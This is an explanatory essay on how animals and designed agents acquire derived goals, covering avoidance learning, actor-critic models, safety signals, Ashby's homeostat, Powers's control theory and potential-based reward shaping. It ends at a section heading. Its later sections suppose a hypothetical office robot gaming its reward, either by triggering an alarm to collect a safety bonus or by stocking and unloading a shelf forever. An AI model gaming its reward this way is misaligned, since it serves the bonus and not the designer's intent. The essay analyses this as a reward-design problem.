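Early psychologists treated avoidance as a reflex, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) gives two reasons why avoidance didn't fit that description. The experimenter usually chose a voluntary movement as the response, and that movement cancelled the shock, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whether they salivated or not. Avoidance therefore looked more like behaviour that an animal learns through reward. But the behaviourists of the time wouldn't explain an action by an event that hadn't happened, such as the cancelled shock.

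### Fear as a learned pain

Clark Hull's drive-reduction theory, which Keramati and Gutkin later developed into a reward function, gave a partial answer. According to Hull, an animal repeats actions that reduce a drive such as hunger or pain. A rat that crosses in time isn't in pain, so the theory explains the crossing only if the rat has some other drive to reduce. Neal Miller proposed that this drive was fear, which the rat acquires through experience.

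In a 1948 experiment, Miller gave rats shocks in a white compartment until they ran through an open door into a black one. He then stopped the shocks permanently and closed the door, which the rats could now open by turning a small wheel. Many of them learned to turn it. When the wheel stopped working and a bar opened the door instead, they learned to press the bar. Neither action had ever ended a shock, so Miller concluded that the rats learned both because escaping the white compartment relieved their fear of it.

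*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes a similar result. Rodents repeatedly received an unavoidable shock about 10 seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then opened a way out and switched off the shocks at the same time. Over the next 20 trials, the animals left sooner and sooner after the light came on, even though the shocks had stopped.

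In motivated learning, the shock is a primitive pain and the animal's fear of the light is an acquired one. Fear responds to the approach of something harmful, whereas Starzyk's original abstract pains respond to the lack of something useful. But an agent can learn from either kind of pain to take an action that never relieved the primitive pain.

Orval Mowrer turned this idea into the two-factor theory of avoidance. First, the animal learns to fear the tone simply because a shock follows it. Then it learns to cross because crossing gets it away from the tone, which reduces its fear. Miller attributed all the reinforcement in avoidance to fear reduction, whereas Mowrer used it to explain only the second step.

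Mowrer regarded avoiding the shock as a by-product. In his view, the rat is trying to get rid of the warning, and it avoids the shock only because the experimenter has arranged for the same response to turn off the warning and prevent the shock.

Macdonald, Ma and colleagues (2026) separated turning off the tone from preventing the shock in *A synaptic mechanism for encoding the learned value of action-derived safety*. After five days of ordinary training, they gave mice a session in which crossing always turned off the tone. Crossing in one direction also always prevented the shock, but in the other direction about 22% of successful crossings still ended in a shock. Mice that cared only about the tone would have treated both directions alike. They report that performance depended strongly on how reliably crossing prevented the shock, so the mice had learned something about the shock as well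 as the tone.

### Avoidance without fear

If fear drives avoidance, an animal should stop avoiding when it is no longer afraid. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne published a test of this with dogs that had learned to avoid a shock by jumping a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters permanently turned off the shock and kept playing the buzzer, which normally reduces fear, but the dogs went on jumping for a long time.

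According to Krypotos and colleagues, the argument relies on how the procedure usually affects fear, so the dogs may have been more afraid than expected. Defenders of the theory also responded to the weak link between avoidance and visible fear by defining fear as an internal state or expectation, according to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary*, which accompanies a textbook on learning. This saves the theory but makes it harder to test, because an animal that looks calm can still count as afraid.

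Evidence from therapy also counts against a simple link between fear and avoidance. In exposure therapy, a patient stays in a feared situation until the fear declines. Two-factor theory implies that leaving early is harmful, since the sudden relief would reward escape. But patients improved about equally whether they ended a session with high or low fear.

Rats can even learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without any warning signal, so there is no tone to fear or escape from. A supporter of Mowrer can answer that the passage of time is itself a warning, because a shock is more likely the longer the rat has waited.

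Only some animals show persistent avoidance, however. *A history of avoidance does not impact extinction learning in male rats* reports that earlier studies of one common task found it in about 25% of animals, and its own experiments in considerably fewer. The rodents that learned to leave after the shocks had stopped eventually slowed down, but only after about 270 trials.

*Measuring maladaptive avoidance* gives several reasons why an animal might keep avoiding a cue that has become harmless. Some animals may still be afraid. If they avoid the cue every time, they also get few chances to learn that the shock is off, because a successful crossing feels the same either way. Others may no longer be afraid and avoid the cue out of habit.

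### The actor-critic explanation

Reinforcement learning may explain how a habit could outlast the fear that produced it. In an actor-critic method, the critic learns the value of each state, and the actor learns which action to prefer in that state. Both learn from the same prediction error.

Suppose a shock is worth −1 and safety is worth 0. The critic and actor both start at zero, and each changes by half the error. A mouse gets two shocks before it first crosses in time.

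| Trial | What happens | Error | Value of the tone | Preference for crossing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Shock | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | Shock | −0.5 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Crosses in time | +0.75 | −0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | Crosses in time | +0.38 | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| 5 | Crosses in time | +0.19 | −0.09 | 0.66 |
| Much later | Crosses in time | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

On trial 3, the critic predicts −0.75 and the mouse gets 0, so the prediction error is +0.75. The absence of a shock can therefore act as a reward, but only where the critic predicted a shock. This is why a rat learns nothing from the absence of shocks in its home cage.

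The tone's negative value represents fear, and the first two trials correspond to Mowrer's first step. As the mouse keeps crossing safely, the tone loses its negative value and the errors shrink to zero. But the preference for crossing stays at 0.75, because no error remains to reduce it. In Mowrer's theory, an animal must be afraid each time it avoids, but in the actor-critic account, it can keep avoiding without fear once fear has trained the response.

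Turning off the shock changes nothing in this example, even if it happens just before trial 3, as in the experiment with the light, because a mouse that always crosses gets 0 either way. If the mouse stayed put with the shock off after the tone's value had reached zero, it would also learn nothing, because it would expect 0 and get 0.

The preference would then last forever, but in most rodents it eventually fades. *Computation in Psychotherapy* simulates avoidance with a small penalty for jumping. Suppose the penalty is 0.05, so the value of the tone settles at −0.05. If the mouse stays put once the shock is gone, it does slightly better than expected, and its preference for staying rises by 0.025. The value of the tone rises to −0.025, so the next crossing is slightly worse than expected, and the preference for crossing falls by about 0.013. The first crossing in the table raised that preference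 by 0.38, about 30 times as much. Avoidance would therefore fade slowly, and only after the mouse had failed to cross at least once.

Measurements of dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal each other, broadly fit this account. In an experiment that Lloyd and Dayan describe, dopamine in part of the rat's striatum, a region involved in motivation and action, rose when the rat avoided a shock and fell when it failed to. They tentatively place the critic in the lower part of the striatum and the actor in the upper part. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* describes such models as combining elements of two-factor theory with theories in which animals choose actions by their expected long-term outcome.

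Starzyk's 2012 agent would not behave like Solomon's dogs, because it would only explore when no pain was above its threshold. The actor, by contrast, stores only a tendency to cross when the tone sounds. It has no goal in Rolf and Asada's sense because it has no description of a state to bring about. Persistent avoidance alone is therefore poor evidence that animals derive goals. An animal that works for safety itself would be better evidence.

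### Safety as a reward

A safety signal is a cue that an expected harm will not come. If animals have learned to value safety, they should work for such a cue, even one that has never accompanied food or anything else they like.

*Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans* (Fisher and Urcelay, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which rats pursued safety signals. In one, rats had learned to turn a wheel to avoid shocks and had separately learned that a tone meant no shock. They then turned faster when the tone followed fast turning and slower when it followed slow turning. The tone can't simply have excited or calmed the rats, because its effect depended on which speed it followed.

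Fisher and Urcelay tested whether safety signals also reward people. Participants saw striped patterns on a screen. Patterns tilted one way led to an unpleasant picture or, in the laboratory version, a loud tone. If participants pressed the space bar at the right time, they prevented the picture or tone and saw a safety signal, a coloured shape, for three seconds.

Nothing unpleasant happened during the test, but participants were not told this. They saw two new patterns, tilted halfway between the threatening and the harmless ones. Responding to one produced the safety signal, while the result of responding to the other varied by experiment.

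| Experiment | People | Result of responding to the other pattern | Did people respond more for the safety signal? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 72 | Nothing | Yes |
| 2 | 55 | Same shape in another colour | No |
| 3 | 74 | Another shape in another colour | Yes |
| 4 (laboratory) | 41 | Nothing | Yes |
| 5 (mouse clicks) | 54 | Another shape in another colour | Only in the first half of the test |

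In experiments 1 and 4, people may simply have liked making something appear on the screen. Experiment 3 is better evidence because both responses produced a shape. Fisher and Urcelay suggest that the two signals in experiment 2 were too similar for people to treat them differently. They came up with this explanation after the fact, but it is plausible, since pigeons in an earlier study also responded to tones close to their trained safety signal.

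The fifth experiment tested whether the signal would reward a new action. Participants produced the trained signal more often overall than a new one, about 2.9 times on average compared with 1.5, but the difference was not statistically significant over all eight test trials (p = 0.075). It was significant in the first four (p = 0.023), which Fisher and Urcelay analysed separately after seeing responding drop off.

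Another possible explanation is that people responded more to the new pattern that produced the safety signal because they inferred that it was threatening. During training, the signal had appeared only after they responded to threatening patterns. In experiment 5, participants rated the two new patterns as about equally likely to lead to something unpleasant, which counts against this explanation. The first four experiments didn't include these ratings.

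In the actor-critic example, an animal would gain nothing overall by seeking out danger for the relief of reaching safety. When the tone is worth −0.75, its onset makes things worse by 0.75, and crossing only makes up the loss. Lloyd and Dayan stress that the overall error on meeting a threat has to be negative for this reason. If a designer gave a robot an extra reward of 0.2 each time it reached safety, the round trip would bring a net gain of 0.2, and the robot would have a reason to trigger the alarm.

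Psychologists distinguish goals from habits by changing how much an outcome is worth to an animal and checking whether the animal adjusts its behaviour before it experiences the outcome again. A similar test for the office robot would be to wire it to the mains and see whether it still restocks the shelf.

By this test, avoidance can be partly habitual and partly goal-directed. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, researchers changed the value of a rat's safety signal by pairing it with morphine. When lever presses no longer produced the signal, these rats pressed as often as rats that had received the signal and the drug separately. The groups differed only once pressing produced the signal again. The rats apparently pressed out of a habit that the signal reinforced, not in order to get the signal. But Lloyd and Dayan describe rats that received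 painkillers together with the shock and later pressed less to avoid it, so these rats' avoidance still depended on how bad the shock was.

Badarnee, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, cite recent work in which reducing the value of a safety signal weakened avoidance after moderate training but not after prolonged training. Animals may therefore pursue safety as a goal at first and later avoid the threat out of habit. An observer who saw only the well-trained animal could easily conclude that it was pursuing safety for its own sake.

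### A signal for safety in the mouse brain

Macdonald and colleagues looked for a brain signal that represents the value of safety. They trained mice for five days, with 30 tones a day. If a mouse crossed a low hurdle within 15 seconds, the tone ended and the mouse got no shock. The researchers recorded from nerve fibres running from the paraventricular thalamus, a small area near the middle of the brain, to the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum involved in motivation.

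In seven mice, activity in these fibres peaked when the animal started to cross and again when it reached safety. The second peak grew with training even though the tone sounded the same every day, so it was not a fixed response to the tone ending.

They then made safety less valuable by removing the danger. A transparent barrier kept the mice from crossing while the tone played 15 times without a shock. After the barrier was removed, the mice avoided about half as often as before, and the peak at safety was smaller. Both recovered when the shocks returned. However, crossing didn't turn off the tone in the sessions without shocks, which may explain part of the drop.

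In another experiment, they used light to silence the fibres for five seconds after each successful crossing. Seven mice with silenced fibres avoided less than eight controls, and the difference was still there on a sixth day without the light. To find out why, Macdonald and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the results:

new probability of avoiding = *p* + α(β − *p*),

where *p* is the current probability, α is the learning rate and β is the value of safety. Suppose a mouse starts with a 10% chance of avoiding. The two parameters then have different effects.

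| Mouse | α | β | Avoidance after 10 trials | After 50 trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 0.2 | 0.9 | 81% | 90% |
| Learns more slowly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 62% | 90% |
| Values safety less | 0.2 | 0.6 | 55% | 60% |

These values are invented, but they show how the model separates the two explanations. A slow learner catches up, while a mouse that values safety less levels off at a lower level. Silencing the fibres significantly reduced β (p = 0.045) but not α (p = 0.10). Macdonald and colleagues conclude that the pathway supports the value of safety and that the mice could still learn the action.

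The second half of that conclusion is less certain than the first. With so few mice, the lack of a significant difference in learning rate doesn't show that there was none, and the result for value only just reached significance. In this model, β is also the level at which avoidance settles, so anything that made mice settle at a lower level, such as tiredness or distraction, would look like a lower value of safety. Stimulating the pathway instead of silencing it raised β but also lowered the learning rate, so stimulation didn't change β alone.

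A test of effort avoids some of these problems. Mice with their heads held still ran on a wheel to avoid a puff of air, and researchers increased the required distance until the mice gave up. The same 13 mice gave up sooner when the researchers used light to silence the pathway, while the light had no significant effect on 10 control mice. This is more direct evidence that the signal affects how hard a mouse will work for safety, and it doesn't depend on the learning model.

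In *The Neural Basis of Avoidance Learning and Its Relation to Safety Processing*, Claes, Laing and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in people by scanning the brains of 82 healthy volunteers with a 7 tesla scanner. The volunteers first learned that two shapes led to a burst of loud noise and that a combination of shapes was safe. They then got a switch that could cancel the noise for one of the threatening shapes but not for the other. Each shape appeared eight times in this phase, and volunteers believed they had a limited number of presses.

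They quickly learned when the switch worked. Areas deep in the brain that respond to threats and help with learning were more active during the first four trials with the avoidable shape than during the last four. These included the substantia nigra, which supplies dopamine to the striatum. Successful avoidance activated parts of the cortex associated with safety more than failed avoidance did. It also activated the nucleus accumbens more than the safe combination did, which suggests that producing safety is more rewarding than just being told about it.

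Claes and colleagues had also predicted that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area linked to the value of safety, would become more active in later trials, but they didn't find this. They also measured no relationship between a person's brain activity and behaviour, so the scans can't show that these areas caused anyone to avoid the noise. Volunteers knew from the instructions that the switch might cancel the noise, so they had to learn when to use it but didn't have to discover the goal.

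### How far from the shock?

An animal's built-in reactions to danger, such as freezing and fleeing, can prevent it from learning useful goals from an innate penalty. Lloyd and Dayan describe squirrel monkeys that couldn't stop themselves from pulling on a leash whenever they received a shock, although pulling brought the next shock sooner. Starzyk and colleagues allow a designer to build in links between a robot's primitive pains and its actions, which could cause the same problem.

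The animal also needs some control over the penalty. In Macdonald and colleagues' study, some mice received the same tones and shocks as a trained partner but couldn't prevent them, and these mice didn't learn to cross at the tone. Dogs given inescapable shocks in one place were later slow to try to escape in another, where escape was possible. An animal that expects its actions to make no difference explores less and may never find an action that works. Lloyd and Dayan note that actor-critic models do not yet fully account for innate reactions or control.

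When these conditions are met, animals can build goals from an innate negative signal and do more than respond directly to pain. Miller's rats learned new actions to escape a place they had come to fear, and other rats changed how fast they turned a wheel to hear a tone that meant safety.

The animals' learned goals stay close to the shock, though. Fear is one step from it, and the safety signal is perhaps two. In Starzyk's simulations, the chain that starts with hunger extends to a school, and the agent can maintain every link while it isn't hungry. Most of the animals described here acted only after a warning sounded.

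People can spread avoidance more widely. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants first learned to sort eight symbols into two arbitrary groups. One symbol from the first group then came with a shock, which participants learned to avoid by pressing a button. They also pressed it for other symbols in that group, which had never come with a shock. This extends a single fear to more cues, but it doesn't create a chain in which each goal serves the one before.

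The closest parallel to the office robot's trips to the basement is the rat that avoids shocks that come without warning, because it acts while nothing bad is happening. None of these experiments tested a longer chain, such as a rat that earns tokens to open the door out of the shock box and keeps collecting them on days when no tone sounds.

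## How do control systems acquire new set points?

A rat that keeps avoiding a shock holds something unpleasant at zero. A thermostat does a similar job without learning. It measures a room's temperature and compares it with the set point, the temperature somebody chose on the dial. The difference is the error, and the heater works to reduce it. The heat then changes the next measurement, which forms a feedback loop. *Can Control Hierarchies be Developed and Optimised Progressively?* (Hawker, 2021) contrasts this with a toaster, which has no such loop because its heat doesn't move its dial.

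Suppose the dial is set to 20°C and it is 0°C outside. The room loses 100 watts for each degree above the outside temperature, and the heater supplies 900 watts for each degree of error. The room settles at 18°C, where an error of 2 degrees produces the 1,800 watts that the room loses. A controller that kept raising the heat for as long as the room was too cold would bring the room to 20°C instead. It would then keep supplying 2,000 watts even though the error that produced this output was gone.

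Neither controller can change its own set point. In engineering, as Hawker notes, the set point usually comes from outside, whereas a living thing has to produce its own set points, such as how much milk a person wants in tea. Keramati and Gutkin also take the set points as given in their model of bodily needs. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby and the control theorist William Powers both tried to explain how a system could adjust itself without outside intervention.

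### Rewiring until the trouble stops

*Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may walk almost into the flames, spit at them or crouch, but it eventually learns to sit where it is neither too hot nor too cold.

Ashby's explanation starts with essential variables, which must stay within certain limits for an animal to survive. Unlike hair length, blood pressure is an essential variable, because a drop from 120 to 30 millimetres of mercury is quickly fatal. The species determines the limits, and the animal can't change them.

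When an essential variable gets too close to a limit, the system makes a random change to its own wiring. If that doesn't help, it makes another. The first arrangement that moves the variable back from the limit stays in place, because nothing triggers a further change. Ashby called such a system ultrastable. Di Paolo (2006) describes it as double feedback, in which one loop runs through the environment and a second rewires the first.

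Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, to test the idea. It had four pivoted magnets, and each magnet's tilt controlled an electric current that pushed on the other magnets. Depending on the direction and strength of the pushes, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung further and further away. If a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a switch started stepping through 25 settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Each setting changed the pushes on that magnet. The four switches allowed 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations, and each switch paused for two or three seconds between steps to give a good setting time to work.

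In one run with a single magnet, Ashby reversed a connection so that the current pushed the magnet the wrong way. The next three settings failed and the fourth worked. In another run, he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre that was not part of the design. The homeostat found settings that worked with the fibre, and they stopped working when he removed it.

The homeostat's magnets always returned to the same centre, so it found new ways to hold an old set point. The kitten's body temperature also has fixed limits, but the kitten has learned to keep a distance from the fire that nobody specified. An observer could call that distance a new set point, although the kitten's brain may not store it as a separate quantity.

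Random rewiring works only if the system detects trouble in time to prevent serious damage. Ashby describes a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain. Her mother several times smelled burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove. A robot that is penalized for damage has the same problem if the penalty rises only after the damage is done.

The method can also be extremely slow. Ashby supposes that a random arrangement has a one-in-ten chance of suiting any given situation, and that finding a suitable one takes a second on average. Finding one that suits *N* situations at once then takes about

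10^(*N* − 1) seconds.

Adapting to three situations at once would take about a minute and a half, and adapting to twenty would take 3.2 billion centuries. A system that could adapt to the twenty one at a time, keeping each solution, would need only about 20 seconds. The homeostat usually couldn't do this, because adapting to a second situation destroyed its adaptation to the first.

Ashby therefore proposed that brains consist of many parts that can adapt separately, often in a particular order. In experiments by Wolfe and Cowles, chimpanzees learned to exchange tokens for fruit, and then to open puzzle boxes to get tokens. They learned the second task only if they had already learned the first one well. Starzyk's simulated agent builds its chain of goals in the same order. The chimpanzees' chain was short, but it resembles the agent's more closely than anything in the avoidance experiments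 does.

### Loops that set each other's targets

Powers's perceptual control theory arranges feedback loops in layers. A higher loop's output is the set point of a loop below it, and only the lowest loops act on the world.

Hawker describes a controller of this kind, designed by Richard Kennaway, which balances a weighted pole on a moving cart. Suppose the weight at the top has to move 1 metre to the right. With invented settings, the first three loops might work as follows:

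1. The position loop has an error of 1 metre. It multiplies this by 0.5 and asks for a speed of 0.5 metres per second.
2. The weight is still at rest, so the speed loop has an error of 0.5. It multiplies this by 0.2 and asks for the weight to be 0.1 metres to the right of the cart.
3. The weight is directly above the cart, so the third loop has an error of 0.1 metres. It asks for the cart to move left, which makes the pole lean right.

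A fourth loop then pushes the cart until it reaches the target speed. The designer supplied only the first target, 1 metre to the right, and the loops calculated the others. These lower set points are subgoals, because they change as the weight moves and each is used only to reach the target above it.

Powers wrote in *Science* that the highest targets are inherited, and linked them to a separate process called reorganisation. This process monitors intrinsic variables, which are much like Ashby's essential variables, and makes random changes to the learned loops for as long as any intrinsic variable is in error. Powers contrasted reorganisation, in which bad results make a behaviour change, with reinforcement, in which good results make it persist.

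### From blood sugar to bread

In early versions of the theory, an intrinsic error could cause changes anywhere in the hierarchy. Powers (2009) proposed instead, in *From Reorganization to Evolution and Back*, that changes happen only in the loop, or perhaps the level, that has the error. If blood glucose falls, the body first burns fat or releases stored glucose. If this isn't enough, a higher loop senses the error as hunger, and the animal looks for food in the ways it has learned. If it still doesn't find enough, the food-seeking loops begin to change at random and keep changing until the animal finds a better method or starves.

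A person could acquire a new set point at this last stage. Suppose a student who eats a loaf of bread a day moves to a village where the shop sometimes closes for two days. Each morning the shop is open, the student makes sure there is one loaf in the cupboard. During closures the student goes hungry, and the connections from hunger to other loops start to change. One change makes the student take longer walks, and another makes them sleep more. Neither helps, so the changes continue until one happens to make hunger raise the target for bread by one loaf per hungry day.

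The student goes hungry for two days during the next closure, which raises the target from one loaf to three. After that, the student can eat one loaf on the last open day and still have two for the closure.

| What the loop controls | Set point | Source of the set point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blood glucose | About 5 millimoles per litre | Inherited |
| Hunger | Zero | Inherited |
| Loaves in the cupboard | Three | Built up by past hunger |
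| Distance from the shop | Zero, when bread is short | Bread loop |
| Walking speed | 1.4 metres per second on the way | Distance loop |

Like the heater that stayed on at zero error, the bread target stays at three loaves even when the student isn't hungry, so the student still buys bread. This makes a full cupboard a derived goal, whereas getting to the shop is only a subgoal.

### Tests of reorganisation

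For about 20 years, Powers had no efficient way to make the random changes. The solution came from *E. coli*, a bacterium that can't steer. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It tumbles again sooner if the concentration of a nutrient is falling, and later if the concentration is rising.

Powers applied the same rule to the strengths of connections. Each strength drifts at its own steady rate until a tumble replaces the rates with random new ones. The next tumble comes sooner if the error is growing than if it is shrinking. In one model with two variables, this method was 50 to 70 times as efficient as random jumps.

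Powers (2003), in *E-coli reorganization principle*, turned the rule into a computer demonstration. The player can only tap a key that sends a moving dot in a random direction, but on average still reaches a target at least half as fast as by steering. The method slows as the number of variables grows, though Powers found it still respectably fast with as many as 50.

The slowdown follows from geometry. If the searcher immediately abandons any direction that takes it farther from the target, the remaining directions bring it closer, on average, at 64% of the speed of the direct route when there are two variables. This falls to about 22% with 14 variables, 11% with 50 and 6% with 196.

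Powers also simulated an arm with 14 joint angles and a control loop for each. At first every loop affected every joint, through 14 × 14 = 196 adjustable weights. Random changes to the weights removed most of the unwanted connections, until each loop controlled its own joint without disturbing the others. This worked both when each loop adjusted its own 14 weights in response to its own error and when all 196 weights changed together in response to the combined error. The first method was only a little faster. Its advantage was smaller than the percentages above suggest, perhaps because each loop's error also depended on what the other 13 loops were changing at the time, which made it a less reliable guide to whether the loop's own changes helped.

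The arm simulation is good evidence that random changes can tune many connected loops, but weaker evidence about new goals, because Powers had already decided which quantities the loops would control. He suggested that random changes could also form new levels of control from spare neurons, but the simulation had only one level.

Hawker also objects that reorganisation doesn't specify how a new level forms, and that one badly adjusted loop in a large hierarchy can cause a large error, which may lead to random changes in loops that were working well. Restricting changes to the loop with the error, as Powers proposed in 2009, should help with the second objection. But a loop can have an error because one below it has failed, and then the wrong loop would be changed.

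Researchers have used robots to test the hierarchy more than reorganisation. In a 1999 simulation, a six-legged robot with layered loops walked to a goal and went up and down small flights of stairs. A physical version built in 2005 could keep itself level after minor disturbances but never walked fully. Hawker attributes this mainly to the practical difficulty of building the robot.

Hawker's own method relies less on chance by using recorded experience. If controlling one quantity requires controlling another, the method places the first above the second in the hierarchy. Out of billions of possible hierarchies, it consistently reproduced effective ones that engineers had designed by hand. Adjusting the loops level by level also gave more consistent results than adjusting them all at once, and the resulting controllers performed better in situations that were not part of their training.

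There is also some behavioural evidence for the *E. coli* rule. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* describes an experiment by Marken in which pressing a bar was as likely to lead away from the goal as towards it. Presses became more likely as progress got worse, which the rule predicts. However, a reinforcement learner that could sense its progress might learn to do the same, because a random change of direction is most useful when the current direction is bad.

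### Loops that only push away

The loops described so far reduce the distance from a set point. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier also describe loops that increase the distance from a reference the agent wants to avoid. Such a loop moves the agent away from the reference but does not specify where to stop. Carver and Scheier therefore expect an approach goal to take over in most cases. For example, a teenager who wants above all not to resemble their parents may end up copying a group of friends.

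Suppose a robot is 1 metre from a hot pipe, and an avoidance loop increases its distance by 10% at each step. After 50 steps it is about 117 metres away and still accelerating. Now add an approach loop that closes half the gap to a dock 4 metres from the pipe. If *x* is the distance from the pipe, then

next *x* = *x* + 0.1*x* + 0.5(4 − *x*) = 0.6*x* + 2.

The robot settles at 5 metres, slightly beyond the dock, but only because the approach loop is the stronger of the two. If that loop closed only 5% of the gap at each step, the robot would still move away without limit.

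This argument assumes that the penalty never falls to zero. If the robot were penalised only within 3 metres of the pipe, it could stop 3 metres away without an approach goal. Most primitive penalties can fall to zero in the same way, as the office robot's does.

Ashby quotes a description of *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube. When an experimenter sends a cloud of particles at it, it bends aside, briefly reverses the current of water around its mouth, then contracts into its tube. If the particles keep coming, it breaks loose, swims away and builds a new tube elsewhere. It doesn't seem to need a destination, because it can stop when the irritation stops.

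Experiments on safety signals show that people and rats can come to pursue safety itself, so approach goals can develop alongside avoidance. But they don't show that avoidance needs an approach goal. Many of the avoidance experiments can't settle the question, because the box already had a safe half for the animal to run to. The evidence fits a weaker version of Carver and Scheier's claim, in which either an approach goal or a penalty that falls to zero can limit avoidance.

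### What each method blames for an error

Ashby, Powers and Starzyk all start with a few fixed signals, but they differ in what the system learns and in what it changes when something goes wrong.

| | Ashby | Powers | Motivated learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed | Limits of essential variables | Set points of intrinsic variables | Primitive pains |
| Learned | Wiring that keeps the variables within limits | Connections between loops, which determine the lower set points | Which shortages are painful, how painful they are and what relieves them |
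| Blamed for an error | Nothing in particular | At most a loop or level, but no particular connection | The action just taken in response to a pain |

In motivated learning, each abstract pain gives separate feedback on one step of a chain, so the agent can trace a failure to a single action. Dividing a problem this way cuts the time in Ashby's example from 3.2 billion centuries to 20 seconds, but in motivated learning the division depends on the agent's ready-made sensors and pain centres.

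Powers pointed out in 2013 that reorganisation, the random rewiring he had modelled, responds only to the presence of an error and not to what the error is about. Ashby estimated that a designer stabilising an ordinary system with a thousand variables would have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly, whereas an ultrastable system of that size would need only about six specifications. Random rewiring is general but slow, because a failed change gives no information about which connection to try next.

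A compromise is to give each level of a hierarchy its own error and let the lower levels learn first. *A differential Hebbian framework for biologically-plausible motor control* (2020) proposes such a hierarchy and suggests that a natural reward at each level could help with finding subgoals, though this is still a direction for research.

Both approaches can credit the wrong thing. If a colleague swaps the office robot's battery pack while the robot is opening a door, motivated learning would credit the door-opening with restoring the charge. Reorganisation would stop, leaving whatever wiring the robot had at that moment, and start again when the charge next fell too low.

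An abstract pain slowly fades if the agent stops using the resource, whereas Ashby's and Powers's systems keep an arrangement until a new error disturbs it. If the village shop started opening every day, the student would no longer need three loaves, but without hunger there would be no error to lower the target. The student would keep stocking the cupboard unless the extra bread caused an error elsewhere, for instance by using up the rent money.

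## How do derived goals depart from what the designer intended?

A student who still keeps three loaves of bread after the village shop starts opening every day is pursuing a goal that hunger no longer justifies. Starzyk and colleagues accept that their machine may also depart from its designer's goals and neglect a primitive pain. They equate the designer's goals with the ones that primitive pains control. This is often only roughly true, because a designer who installs a battery penalty usually wants more than a charged battery.

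Neglecting a primitive pain isn't necessarily goal drift. Suppose the office robot hauls packs for ten steps on a low battery, at an extra penalty of 1 per step. The packs then save it a penalty of 1 per step for the next 30 steps. Whether the hauling is worthwhile depends on how much the designer cares about later steps.

| Discount rate | Cost of hauling | Later saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
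| 0.99 | 9.6 | 23.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 |

In the harsh 2012 world, the motivated learner neglected its hunger for a while and was much better off later. That neglect served the designers' objective over the whole run, though a designer who cared mainly about the next few steps would not have approved of it.

But the agent neglected its hunger because its abstract pains were stronger at the time, not because it had worked out that doing so would help. The office robot would haul packs for the same reason even if it never needed them again. The ten steps would then save nothing, which would be goal drift. Drift can also occur without neglect, if the robot keeps its penalty at zero all night by doing things the designer never wanted.

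### When does an extra reward change the best behaviour?

An agent that rewards itself for relieving an abstract pain adds something to the designer's reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions leave the best policy, or way of acting, unchanged. They give each state a number called its potential, which can be higher for more promising states. A safe bonus for moving from one state to the next is

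bonus = γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state,

where γ is the discount rate. If the potentials along the way are Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀.

The later potentials cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. The bonuses therefore shift the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. This works for endless tasks if γ is below 1 and the potentials stay bounded. If the task can end, the designer also has to give every final state a potential of zero.

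A plain bonus for reaching a subgoal doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 1 each time it stocks the bare shelf, and stocking and unloading each take one step. In the safe version, the stocked shelf has a potential of 1 and the bare shelf a potential of 0. The discount rate is 0.9, and the shelf starts bare.

| What the robot does | Total plain bonus | Total potential-based bonus |
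| --- | --- | --- |
| Never stocks the shelf | 0 | 0 |
| Stocks it once and leaves it | 1 | 0 |
| Stocks and unloads it forever | 5.3 | 0 |

With the plain bonus, the robot does best by stocking and unloading the shelf forever, unless this adds more than about 4.3 to its battery penalties compared with stocking it once. With the potential-based bonus, stocking brings a reward of 0.9, and unloading a step later brings a penalty of 1, which discounting reduces to 0.9. Leaving the shelf stocked brings a penalty of 0.1 per step, which also adds up to 0.9 after discounting.

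A bonus that adds up to zero can still be useful, because the robot gets feedback as soon as it stocks the shelf instead of hours later. Ng and colleagues give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals, and they trace some well-known "bugs" in reward design to bonuses that aren't based on potentials. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves that any change other than a potential-based bonus or a rescaling of all the rewards can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

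Motivated learning's relief signal, the earlier pain minus the current pain, comes close to this form. If the potential of a state is minus its pain, the safe bonus would be the earlier pain minus γ times the current pain. With a discount rate γ of 0.9, the relief signal equals this safe bonus minus a tenth of the current pain. An agent that maximised the relief signal would therefore treat a bare shelf as slightly bad even if nobody needed the packs.

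A larger difference comes from how the agent assigns credit. In the 2012 network, an action changes only the links from the pain that prompted it. Suppose the robot looks after two shelves, has one crate of packs, and receives a pain signal of 0.5 when either shelf is bare. It carries the crate from the east shelf to the west shelf, which relieves the west pain but creates an east pain, so it carries the crate back. Both trips count as successes and strengthen their links, although nothing has improved. The robot could continue until its battery penalty rose above 0.5.

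The theorem applies to agents that maximise total reward, so it doesn't guarantee anything about an agent that acts on its strongest pain. It is still useful for distinguishing internal rewards that only help an agent learn from those that give it a different goal.

### A penalty that leaves something out

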